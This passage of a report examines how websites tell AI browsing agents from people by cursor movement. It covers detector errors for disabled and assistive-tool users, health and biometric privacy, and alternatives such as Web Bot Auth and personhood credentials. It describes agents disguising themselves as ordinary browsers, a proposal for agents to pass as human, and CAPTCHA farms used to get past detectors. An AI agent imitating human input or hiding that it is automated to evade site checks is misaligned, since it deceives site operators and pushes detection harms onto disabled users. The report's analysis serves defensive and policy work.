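| 100% | Equally likely | Equally likely |

When few agents imitate human movement well, passing the test is as informative as failing it. When half of them do, failing is still strong evidence of software, but passing only doubles the odds that the visitor is a person. When 90% do, passing barely changes those odds, even though the test's false positive rate is the same.

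Recordings of agents from 2026 suggest that most belong near the top of the table, since they hardly moved the pointer. But the share of agents that imitate human movement well depends on what developers choose to build, and it can change faster than human movement does. It probably also differs by purpose. An assistant that books its user's flights has little reason to disguise itself on a site that admits agents, whereas someone running thousands of fake accounts has a strong reason to disguise them. When a site rewards visitors more for passing, developers have more reason to build agents that pass, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the visitor is human.

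## People the models misjudge, and what movement data reveals

A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for a small group than for visitors overall. Suppose 1% of a site's human visitors use software that turns every click into a jump click, and a detector flags all of them but no other people. The false positive rate is 1% overall and 100% for that group. People's movement records can be unusual because of their bodies, equipment or assistive software, and each affects a detector differently.

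### Pointing with a motor impairment

*Goal Crossing with Mice and Trackballs for People with Motor Impairments* (Wobbrock and Gajos, 2008) compared eight people with motor impairments to eight without. Those with impairments were aged 19 to 84 and had conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injuries. They used a mouse, a trackball or both, and one man worked the trackball with the backs of his fingers.

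The average times of both groups followed Fitts's law closely. With a mouse, people without impairments took 0.27 seconds plus 0.173 seconds per bit, and people with impairments took 0.52 seconds plus 0.326 seconds per bit. For a 4-bit movement, that is 0.96 seconds against 1.83. The paths also differed. These are averages for one mouse movement:

| Measure | Without impairment | With impairment |
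|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction towards or away from the target | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Changes of direction from side to side | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Times the cursor left the target and came back | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Length of the path (pixels) | 291 | 336 |

The targets were 256 pixels away on average, so path efficiency was roughly 0.88 in one group and 0.76 in the other. *Mouse movements of motion impaired users* (2004), a smaller study of six motion-impaired and three able-bodied people, reports that some of the impaired users paused more often and for longer, and needed up to five times as many submovements for the same task. Clicking can be as hard as aiming. Wobbrock and Gajos cite a 1999 study of 20 people with motor impairments in which the mouse moved during 28% of clicks.

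Fitts's law fits individuals less well than it fits the group. In *The Reliability of Fitts's Law as a Movement Model*, Sharif, Pao and colleagues (2020) examined its consistency for people with and without limited fine motor function. The correlation between difficulty and time was below 0.90 in 92.5% of sessions with motor-impaired participants, according to A11y Paradise's summary of the study. A site that treated a poor fit as a sign of automation would therefore flag many of these people.

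However, most current agents' records contain less movement than typical users' records, while these participants' records contain extra strokes, detours and corrections. A detector that looks for jump clicks or overly straight paths should readily classify such movements as human. Misclassification is more likely with a detector that learns only from human data and flags whatever is rare, or with a classifier whose training data included nobody similar. Software that steadies a shaky cursor adds a different risk, because it can make the path look calculated.

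### Age and equipment

*Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues, 2019) has the largest sample on age, with 229,017 people aged 5 to 85 who took an online mouse test. Those in their late teens moved fastest and most smoothly, but errors in the larger movements generally became rarer throughout adulthood. An older person may therefore be slow and accurate, a combination that would be rare in data collected from students to train a detector. The participants were volunteers, so they may have been healthier than average.

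The input device can matter as much as the user's age. Findlater and Zhang, in *Input Accessibility*, published mouse and touchscreen data from over 700 people and analysed 318 of them, aged 18 to 83. Pham, Whitlow and colleagues (2022) later analysed the same dataset in *Input Accessibility* and concluded that the input device mattered as much as age or motor impairment. Wobbrock and Gajos's trackball results support this. Among people without impairments, each extra bit of difficulty took 0.25 seconds with a trackball, almost 50% longer than with a mouse.

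A site can make some allowance for touchscreens, because browsers report touch separately. Touchpads are harder to allow for, because browsers generally report them as mice. In *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, White and Horvitz (2019) told participants to use a mouse and had to trust that they did, because their script could not distinguish a mouse from a trackball or touchpad. A detector has the same problem, and its visitors have not been told which device to use.

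### Tools that leave an agent-like record

Some agents read the accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers. It is not surprising that people who use assistive software can leave similar records, since both select an element without steering a cursor to it. Several tools that many people without disabilities use have similar effects. What the page receives depends on the tool, its settings and the browser, but these are typical possibilities:

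| Tool | What the person does | What may look automated |
|---|---|---|
| Voice control | Says "click Buy", or dictates a sentence | A jump click; a whole phrase that appears at once |
| Switch access | Presses a single button when software highlights the right item | Clicks without a path, at very regular intervals |
| Eye tracking | Looks at a button for a set time | A cursor that leaps between points; the same wait before every click |
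| Keyboard only | Moves with the Tab key and presses Enter | A click without any pointer movement |
| Screen reader | Moves through headings, links and buttons by keyboard | Clicks without a path; sudden scrolling to an element |
| Password manager | Approves the use of a saved login | Two completed fields without any keystrokes |
| Remote desktop | Moves a mouse connected to a different computer | Cursor positions that arrive in bursts, with gaps between them |

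Switch access can make the timing of a person's clicks regular. Suppose the software highlights a new item every second. If the person reacts at about the same speed each time, the intervals between clicks will be close to whole numbers of seconds. A detector that uses a feature such as Chu and colleagues' conditional entropy, which measures how predictable a visitor's timing is, could misclassify the person as a bot because of the software's rhythm.

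Someone who pastes a one-time code and navigates by keyboard produces a paste event and no mouse movement, two of the signs that probably helped Wang and colleagues' classifier recognise agents. This person also presses Tab many times and holds each key down for a human length of time, so a detector could still learn the difference, but only if it is trained on examples of such users.

The recent agent studies probably included few users of assistive technology, because their human samples were small or narrow. Wang and colleagues' study, for example, had 56 students. If 1% of people use a particular tool, a random sample of that size has a 57% chance of including none of them. No one seems to have published error rates for users of assistive technology for any of these detectors.

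A site can sometimes recognise assistive software and exempt its users. ChromeVox, a screen reader that runs as a browser extension, leaves traces that a web page can find, and *Broken Access* (2026) confirms that a page can detect it accurately. But the study presents this as a threat, because attackers could use it to target blind people. An exemption would also give agents a reason to imitate the traces. A site could instead ask disabled people to register, but Sajka, White and Cooper (2021) report in *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* that disabled people and the organisations that serve them usually oppose such schemes strongly, because of privacy and stigma.

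### What accessibility guidance and the law require

*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* is a draft note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters. The note applies the term to any method of telling the two apart, including silently scoring behaviour.

The W3C's main accessibility standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), permits CAPTCHAs if a text label explains what the puzzle is for and the site offers versions that use different senses, such as a picture and a sound. Sajka and colleagues stress that this exception covers only the content of the puzzle. The rest of the site must still meet the other guidelines, including the one that requires that people can operate a page by keyboard alone.

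The 2023 version, WCAG 2.2, also limits memory tests and puzzles at login, and it lists password managers and copy-and-paste as ways to meet this requirement. If a site supports both for accessibility but counts sudden text as evidence of an agent, people who use these features are more likely to be mistaken for agents.

Sajka and colleagues recommend giving people a choice of methods, including fallback options, because any one method excludes someone. Many deaf people cannot use a voice call, and a text message requires an accessible phone that can receive it. The note is five years old, but *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), from the Luxembourg government's accessibility site, accessibilite.public.lu, still refers developers to the note's alternatives. Sajka (2025) wrote to W3C colleagues that an update had stalled because the group had no one who could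 advise it on the current state of the art.

Disability law rarely mentions bot detection, but its general duties can cover it. Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many online shops and consumer banks in the EU to make their services accessible, including their identification, security and payment functions. Very small service companies are exempt, and a business can argue that a measure would impose a disproportionate burden. The UK's Equality Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act imposes a similar duty on businesses open to the public, although courts disagree about how far it applies to businesses that operate only online.

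These duties concern whether a person can use the service. They do not generally prohibit a site from recording cursor movement or calculating a score. A legal problem is more likely when a low score leads to a block or to a puzzle that the person cannot solve, and the site offers no other way to gain access.

### Passive scoring and recourse

Defenders of behavioural detection can fairly reply to these concerns that the older alternative, the CAPTCHA, is worse. Sajka and colleagues welcome non-interactive tests for this reason, and cite Cloudflare's estimate that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average. At that rate, 1,000 people solving one each would spend almost nine hours in total. If a passive detector with a 1% false positive rate sent only ten of them to the puzzle, the total would fall to a little over five minutes. Many disabled people also benefit because they no longer face a puzzle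 at every login.

The saving depends on who those ten people are. If the detector sends keyboard users to a picture puzzle, the people who get the puzzle are less likely than average to be able to solve it. Sajka and colleagues describe this happening with Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which many had considered the most accessible option. It had let people through after they ticked a box, but keyboard users began to get traditional puzzles instead. Some who then asked for the audio version were blocked by a message saying that their computer might be sending automated queries.

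The later reCAPTCHA v3 returns only a score, so the site decides what to do with a suspicious visitor. Google suggests a second check that suits the site, such as two-factor authentication or review by a moderator. Sajka and colleagues fear that many sites will return to the familiar puzzle instead.

A misjudged person can try another device, or contact the company if its contact form is not behind the same detector. People will find it hard to dispute a score they cannot see, particularly when a separate company calculated it. A site could help by telling blocked visitors that it suspects automation and offering them a way to continue that does not depend on movement.

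European data protection law gives a stronger right in serious cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can ask for human review and contest the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a bot score that locks someone out of a bank account. Being blocked from a web shop is probably not significant enough.

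### What cursor data can reveal about health

The features that make some people look unusual to a detector can also indicate why they move that way. Gajos and colleagues designed their mouse test, called Hevelius, to measure ataxia, which is a loss of coordination, and parkinsonism, the slowness, stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease. Patients clicked a series of targets in a clinic, usually for about three minutes, and the researchers calculated 32 features of their movements. The classifiers produced these results:

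| Comparison | Patients detected | Healthy people wrongly classed as patients |
|---|---|---|
| 46 people with parkinsonism, 29 healthy | 91% | 0% |
| 95 people with ataxia, 29 healthy | 93% | 10% |
| 16 people with mild ataxia, 29 healthy | 75% | 3% |

The last row is the most striking because the clinical rating scale had recorded no abnormality in those patients' dominant arms. In a later study, *Real-life ankle submovements and computer mouse use reflect patient-reported function*, models from the first study also separated "preataxic" participants from healthy controls.

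The reported accuracy may be inflated, though. The healthy group was 26 years old on average and the parkinsonism group 66. Gajos and colleagues used their online volunteers to adjust for age, but they acknowledge that some effect of age may remain. With only 29 healthy people, finding no errors is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

Newer studies have tested people outside the clinic. Zawad, Tumpa and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data*, asked 261 people to trace a line, a wave and a spiral on a website that recorded the cursor only twice a second. Their best model achieved an F1 score of 0.90 at distinguishing people who reported a Parkinson's diagnosis from people without one, though nobody checked the diagnoses against medical records. When the researchers trained models on people who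 only suspected they had the disease, the best score for recognising reported diagnoses was 0.76.

Equipment affects these tests too. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases* (Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues, 2025) reports 92% accuracy for a model that detects Parkinson's from tracing, typing and memory tests, based on data from 251 people. The model classed Windows users as having Parkinson's about half as often as Mac users, and left-handed people about half as often as right-handed people. These rates don't account for how many people in each group had the disease. Among people who reported or suspected they had it, the model identified similar shares in all the groups, so the differences don't necessarily mean it was less accurate for some groups.

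All of these participants knew they were taking a test. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) instead used 18 months of ordinary activity on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Of 31 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's, 703 had also typed a statement such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons". Its classifier separated these people from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, which fell to 0.82 with only six months of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 35% of the 703, but for each one it found, it would also flag about 130 people who had not typed such a statement.

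That classifier's two most useful features measured how often people repeated a search, and the next two measured tremor in the cursor. Movement mattered more when White and colleagues compared about 300 people with Parkinson's and 300 with essential tremor, a more common condition that also makes the hands shake. The AUC was 0.92, and it dropped most when they removed the motor features.

White and Horvitz then examined tremor separately by looking for small back-and-forth movements of no more than 15 pixels, which a person is unlikely to make on purpose. In a test with 1,000 people recruited online, they found such movements in 49 of the 67 who reported a hand tremor (73%) and in 32 of the other 933 (3.4%). The slight tremor of a healthy hand is usually too small to appear in a mouse recording, but a stronger tremor in a resting hand can evidently move the cursor.

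They also found these movements in about 14% of 19 million Bing users over 17 days. They cite estimates that essential tremor affects 0.4% to 5.6% of people, so most of those users probably had a jittery cursor for some other reason, and one such event is weak evidence about a person's health.

The Bing log contained one cursor position for every 10 pixels of movement, a coarser record than many bot detectors keep. Microsoft had collected it under its user agreement for an unrelated experiment on how people use search results. White and Horvitz argue that any service that estimates tremor should explain what it records and ask people to opt in.

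A short visit to an online shop would rarely support a diagnosis. Hevelius needs minutes of deliberate clicking, and the Bing classifier improved as months of searches accumulated. The risk is larger for a company that runs detectors on many sites and could link one person's visits. Cloudflare says that Precursor does not connect its signals to persistent profiles, which would prevent such linking as long as the policy holds.

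### When movement data is biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Cursor movement is a behavioural characteristic, so the definition can include it. Article 9 applies stricter rules when an organisation processes biometric data to identify a person uniquely. The organisation then needs one of a short list of justifications, such as explicit consent.

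The answer therefore depends on how the site uses the data. If a bank compares a customer's mouse movements with a stored profile to confirm that the account holder is present, it is processing biometric data to identify someone. The same is probably true if a site compares movements across accounts to detect one person using several of them. A test that only sorts visitors into people and agents doesn't identify anyone, so it probably falls outside Article 9. That could change if the site kept the detailed records and later used them to recognise individuals.

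A site that runs a humanity test must still comply with the rest of the GDPR if it can link the record to a person, for example through a cookie or account. The site needs a legal basis, which may be its legitimate interest in security, and it must tell visitors what it collects and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Separate EU rules require the site to get consent before reading information from a visitor's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for the service. In 2023, the French data protection authority fined the scooter company Cityscoot €125,000, mainly for tracking customers' locations but also for using reCAPTCHA without consent.

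Article 9 also covers health data, whether or not they uniquely identify someone. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article also protects data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A detector that labelled a visitor as a probable screen-reader user, or stored an estimate of their tremor, could therefore be processing health data even if its only purpose was to find bots. It is less clear whether an unanalysed cursor log counts, because someone with the right model might infer an illness from almost any record of behaviour.

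The UK defines biometric data as the GDPR does, but US state laws differ. California's privacy law includes behavioural characteristics, and names typing rhythm as an example, but only if a business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. Illinois's biometric privacy law covers a fixed list that includes fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face or hand, but not cursor movement. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning, so an estimate of tremor from cursor movements could qualify even if the company doesn't use the movements to identify anyone.

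## What human-like movement proves, and other ways to disclose an agent

Suppose a site could be certain that a human hand made every cursor movement it recorded. It would know that a person had controlled the pointer, but not who that person was, how many accounts they had, or whether an AI agent did the rest. In each of these situations, the movement is real but the site can still be wrong about its visitor:

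| Situation | What the movement establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A paid worker solves a CAPTCHA for a bot | A person solved the puzzle | Whether that person is the visitor, and whether a program does everything else |
| A person starts a form and an agent finishes it | A person filled in the first part | Who or what filled in the rest |
| A person carries out an AI's instructions | A person made every click | Whether the person or the AI made the decisions |
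| One person runs many accounts | A person is using each account | Whether the accounts belong to different people |

### A CAPTCHA solved by someone else

Websites usually get their CAPTCHAs from a specialist company. When a visitor solves one, the company sends a token to the visitor's browser, and the website accepts the token as proof that the visitor is human. An attacker can get around this by sending a CAPTCHA farm the details needed to load the puzzle. A worker at the farm solves it on another computer, and the attacker gives the worker's token to the website. The attacker's bot then gets in even if a detector correctly classifies the worker's movements as human. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (Jin, Zhou and Liao, 2023) cites a price as low as $3 per 1,000 puzzles.

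Jin and colleagues therefore test whether the same person solves the puzzle and uses the site afterwards. Their method records movement in both stages, cuts each recording into continuous movements, and joins these into samples of up to 256 points. It describes each point by the horizontal and vertical distance and speed since the previous one. A neural network condenses each sample into a list of numbers, and a classifier compares the lists from the two stages. One classifier serves all users, including people who were not in its training data. It must work on new people to catch farms, because neither attackers nor workers volunteer recordings of themselves.

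On data from 130 people, the method reached an AUC of 0.94 at distinguishing whether two samples came from the same person or different people. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a site that wrongly flagged 1% of honest visitors would catch a little under half of the puzzles solved by someone else. The researchers simulated farms by pairing recordings of different people, so the result may not hold for workers who solve puzzles all day.

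The method also needs human movement in both recordings. If a bot that makes jump clicks takes over after the puzzle, the second recording has no movement to compare, although the sudden lack of movement is itself a clue. If the worker also opens the account, the two recordings match. Honest visitors can fail too, such as a blind person who asks a friend to solve the puzzle, or someone who plugs in a mouse halfway through.

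### When a person and an agent share a visit

People and agents often share a visit for legitimate reasons. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a feature that lets a person step into an automated browser session, for example to log in, deal with a CAPTCHA or type details they don't want to give the software. The person then hands control back to the script. A site that checks movement only at login would record a person, even though a script controls the rest of the visit.

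A detector that gives each visit a single label can't correctly describe a visit shared by a person and an agent. Suppose a person fills in four fields of an insurance form and an agent fills in the other eight. The label "human" would be wrong for eight fields and "agent" for four. The site could label each action separately, but it would then have to base each decision on very few events.

The order in which the customer and the agent act also matters. If an agent fills a shopping basket and the customer presses "Buy", the shop has some evidence that the customer approved the purchase, though not that they read through the basket first. If the customer logs in and the agent presses "Buy", the shop knows only that the customer was there at login.

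A person can also operate the browser while an AI makes all the decisions, as when someone asks a chatbot how to answer a survey and copies its choices. No computer-use agent is involved and the movement record is genuine, but a researcher who wanted the person's opinions has collected the chatbot's answers instead. The person may switch windows before each answer, but people also do that for other reasons, such as checking email, so it doesn't prove they used a chatbot.

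A site could try to catch someone who runs many accounts by comparing movement patterns across all accounts on the site, but the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of accounts. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. Even if the comparison wrongly matched different people only 1% of the time, it would produce about 500,000 false matches.

### What other methods prove

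Other methods use evidence that does not come from movement at all. They answer different questions, so a site may need more than one of them:

| Method | What it proves | Who has to cooperate | Cost in privacy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the request | The agent's operator and the site | Sites can link requests to an operator, but not normally to a user | Agents that don't want to identify themselves send no signature |
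| Proof-of-Agentness challenge | A language model probably helped to answer a question | The agent and the site | Low, since the site receives only an answer | A script can pay a model for the answer |
| Personhood credential | The visitor holds a credential that each person can get only once | An issuer, the person and the site | The issuer has to check who the person is, but sites receive only a pseudonym | People can lend or sell the credential, or give it to an agent |
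| Device attestation | The request comes from a genuine device | The device's maker, the browser and the site | Low if nobody can link the tokens to a device | Agents can run on genuine devices |

### How Web Bot Auth works

Many agents already identify themselves, either by publishing their network addresses or with a user-agent string, a line of text in each request that names the software. Anyone can copy the text, and network addresses can pass from one company to another. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose digital signatures instead. Their document is a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The scheme works in five steps:

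1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs part of each request with the private key. The signed part includes the site's name or the page's full address, the times when the signature begins and expires, and the web address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address or uses a stored copy.
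4. The site checks that the signature matches the key and has not expired.
5. The site applies its own rules for that operator's address. It might admit the agent, limit its requests or block it.

A valid signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or if anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. The scheme also doesn't authenticate the person behind the agent. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one individual would let sites track that person, and suggest keys that represent a company or type of software.

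If a signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can reduce the risk further by also signing the page's address and the type of request. If someone steals the private key, the operator can withdraw the public key, but sites with a stored copy will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh that copy.

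Keeping the signing key secret is harder when the agent runs on the user's own computer. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, someone would probably extract it. The company could keep the key on its servers and sign requests there, but it would then learn more about its users' browsing.

Signatures also cover requests rather than clicks, so the browser may continue to sign requests after an agent hands the mouse over to a person. The signature then identifies the software but not who is controlling it. Meunier and Major point out that an unsigned request does not show whether its sender is a person, a program or someone trying to hide.

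### Which agents sign their requests

Companies began to use Web Bot Auth before the IETF's working group adopted its first draft in September 2026. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents, signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. Cloudflare also named Goose, an agent from the payments company Block, as one of the first in its signed agents category.

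CHEQ, a security company, reports that Shopify announced support for Web Bot Auth in May 2026 and that Google began to sign requests from its bots and crawlers in June. For agents, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes only a test with some that run on Google's infrastructure.

Developers sign their agents' requests mainly because sites may then let the agents in. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025) presents signing as a way to meet fewer CAPTCHAs on sites that allow verified bots, and CHEQ reports that signed agents qualify for higher request limits at Shopify. But identifying an agent can also get it blocked, as apparently happened to Manus in Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free service.

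Some signatures cover many users. AWS planned to give each AgentCore customer a separate key once the standard was final. Until a customer has its own key, a site cannot use the signature to admit that customer's agents while blocking other customers' agents.

### Bots that pose as agents

Attackers can easily misuse an agent's name, as *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports (Pogorelec, 2026). In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic that used the name of a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors, because attackers were trying out stolen passwords in bulk. The security company Cequence, which supplied the figures, counted about one and a half times as many visits from the fake agent as from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

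Cequence also found an agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser on a telecom company's sites, where it logged in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. A browser update revealed it, because the new version's share of this traffic rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. A single operator updating all its cloud browsers together would produce this pattern. Analysts could recognise both the fake agent and the disguised one without examining cursor movement.

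Web Bot Auth would help only against the fake agent. If a site knows that a particular agent always signs its requests, it can reject unsigned traffic that uses the agent's name. But an agent that presents itself as a normal browser gives the site no name to check.

### Proof-of-Agentness

A signature also doesn't show that a language model is involved, since an operator can put an ordinary script behind a signed address. This matters to services that welcome AI agents but don't want scripts to flood them with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a kind of reverse CAPTCHA for these services, in which a visitor must provide evidence that a language model is taking part.

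The service fills a template with randomly chosen names and facts to produce a long report, then asks a question about it. The service can calculate the answer from the facts it chose, but the visitor has to work it out from the text. The service has to keep its templates secret and replace them regularly, because anyone who had them could write a script that finds the answers with fixed rules.

Xu and Li gave 100 such questions to eight language models and two simple scripts. The reports averaged about 820 words. The models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores between 85% and 100%. Their typical response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and each question used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A script that looked for matching words got 21% right, and one that used fixed patterns got 4%.

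A script that answers correctly 21% of the time needs about five attempts on average to pass, so a single question is weak protection. If the service required three correct answers in a row, and the answers were independent, that script would pass about 1% of the time. The models would pass about 90% of the time on average, but the weakest would pass only 61% of the time.

Passing the challenge does not show that a model controls the rest of the visit. Xu and Li acknowledge that someone can use a model to answer the question and a script for everything afterwards. The challenge therefore makes abuse harder but does not prevent it. Passing also does not rule out a person, who could read the report or paste it into a chatbot.

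Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge, using 40 features of shopping visits. The data contained 72 visits by 12 people, 216 by agents and 432 by scripted bots, some of which used agent software to pose as agents. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy when tested on a task and on people absent from their training data. A random forest classified all 600 test visits correctly.

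None of the classifiers labelled a human visit as a bot or an agent, but the test contained only 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if those visits were independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 12%. The classifiers erred only in telling agents and bots apart. Logistic regression, for example, labelled 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents. Models of human movement offer little help with this task because neither agents nor bots move the pointer by hand.

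### Personhood credentials and device attestation

To limit each person to one account, a site needs evidence that the person has not already opened another. In 2024, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let people prove that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives each person at most one credential. When someone opens an account, software on their device proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a pseudonym for that site. If the same person tries to open a second account, the site receives the same pseudonym. Different sites receive different pseudonyms, so they cannot compare pseudonyms to discover that they share a customer.

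How strict the limit is depends on which issuers a site accepts. If it accepts five, someone with a credential from each can open five accounts. The credential also doesn't show who is using it, because its holder can lend it, sell it or let an agent use it. Adler and colleagues see some value in letting an agent use it, because a person could vouch for the agent this way. The site would then know that a real person is behind the agent, even if nobody is operating the computer.

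The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. It scans people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. In 2024, the Spanish and Portuguese data protection authorities ordered the company to temporarily stop collecting this biometric data. EU countries have to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these can support pseudonyms. But a wallet works as a personhood credential only if each person can have only one pseudonym per site.

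Device attestation provides evidence about the machine instead of the person. Apple introduced one version, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When a site requests a token, Apple confirms that the device is genuine and its account is in good standing. A separate company then issues the token without learning which device it is for, and the site receives only confirmation that the device passed.

An agent in a data centre usually fails such a check because it doesn't run on a consumer device. An agent that controls a supported browser on its user's laptop can pass. Attestation therefore separates agents by where they run, and someone with a rack of real phones can defeat it. Attestation also gives device makers influence over which browsers and computers can use the web. Google dropped a related proposal, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 after critics raised this objection.

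### Machine-like input as a disclosure convention

Most current agents make jump clicks, which a page can record without any new standard. Developers could agree to keep their agents clicking this way, so that the clicks serve as a label. Unlike a signed request, this label would mark individual actions. On the shared insurance form, the record would show where the agent took over from the person.

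However, jump clicks would be a poor label in other ways. People who use voice control or switch access, and almost everyone on a phone, would appear to be agents. The label also wouldn't identify the agent, so a site could not use it to admit one agent and block another. And some buttons appear only when the pointer moves over them, so an agent may have to move the pointer to do its job.

An explicit flag avoids the confusion with assistive technology. Under the W3C's WebDriver standard, browsers already set the property "navigator.webdriver" to "true" when they are under automated control, and any page can read it. Like a signature, the flag works only if the agent's operator cooperates, because whoever controls the browser can change it.

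A more modest rule would let agents move the pointer but not imitate human hesitation, tremor or missed clicks to avoid detection. Developers could still show a smoothly moving cursor to help users follow what an agent is doing, because software can draw the cursor on the screen without sending its movement to the page. Developers have said much more about how their agents identify themselves than about how those agents move the pointer, and a clear public policy on imitating human input is hard to find.

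Such a rule would conflict with Zhu and colleagues' aim of letting agents pass as human on platforms that block them. Their complaint about blocking is reasonable, but sites are likely to respond to imitation with stricter tests. Much of the harm would then fall on people whose movements are unusual.

### Whether the law reaches an agent that only clicks

Most disclosure law doesn't cover an agent that clicks without talking to anyone. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be informed when they are interacting directly with an AI system, so it probably doesn't apply when an agent presses "Buy" on an automated page. It is less clear whether it applies in a shared online document, where other people may watch an agent's cursor move and take it for a colleague's. Article 50(2) requires the marking of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but doesn't cover clicks.

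California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California while hiding that it is a bot, if the aim is to deceive that person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose actions are not substantially the result of a person. An agent that buys something through its user's ordinary account probably doesn't meet this definition, and an automated checkout is not a person it could deceive. The law is more likely to apply to an agent that runs an account full of fake recommendations.

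A website's terms of use can apply more directly to an agent that clicks, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows. In its original complaint, Amazon alleged that the agent's failure to identify itself was both computer fraud and a breach of Amazon's terms, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

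On 9 March 2026, Amazon won a district court order that barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it in August. The judges attributed the access to the user and were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminally liable.

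*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the judges its agent was like the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the agent as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide which comparison was better, and said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents.

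Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and Ropes & Gray points to an earlier dispute in which such terms worked. An appeals court ruled that the data company hiQ did not break the anti-hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn pages. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A day earlier, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

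Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a declaration. The notice it shows Muse's users refers to conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. A shop can use such conditions to forbid undeclared agents, even those that never converse with anyone. But the shop may find the conditions easier to enforce against its customers, who accepted them, than against the agent's developer, which may not have.
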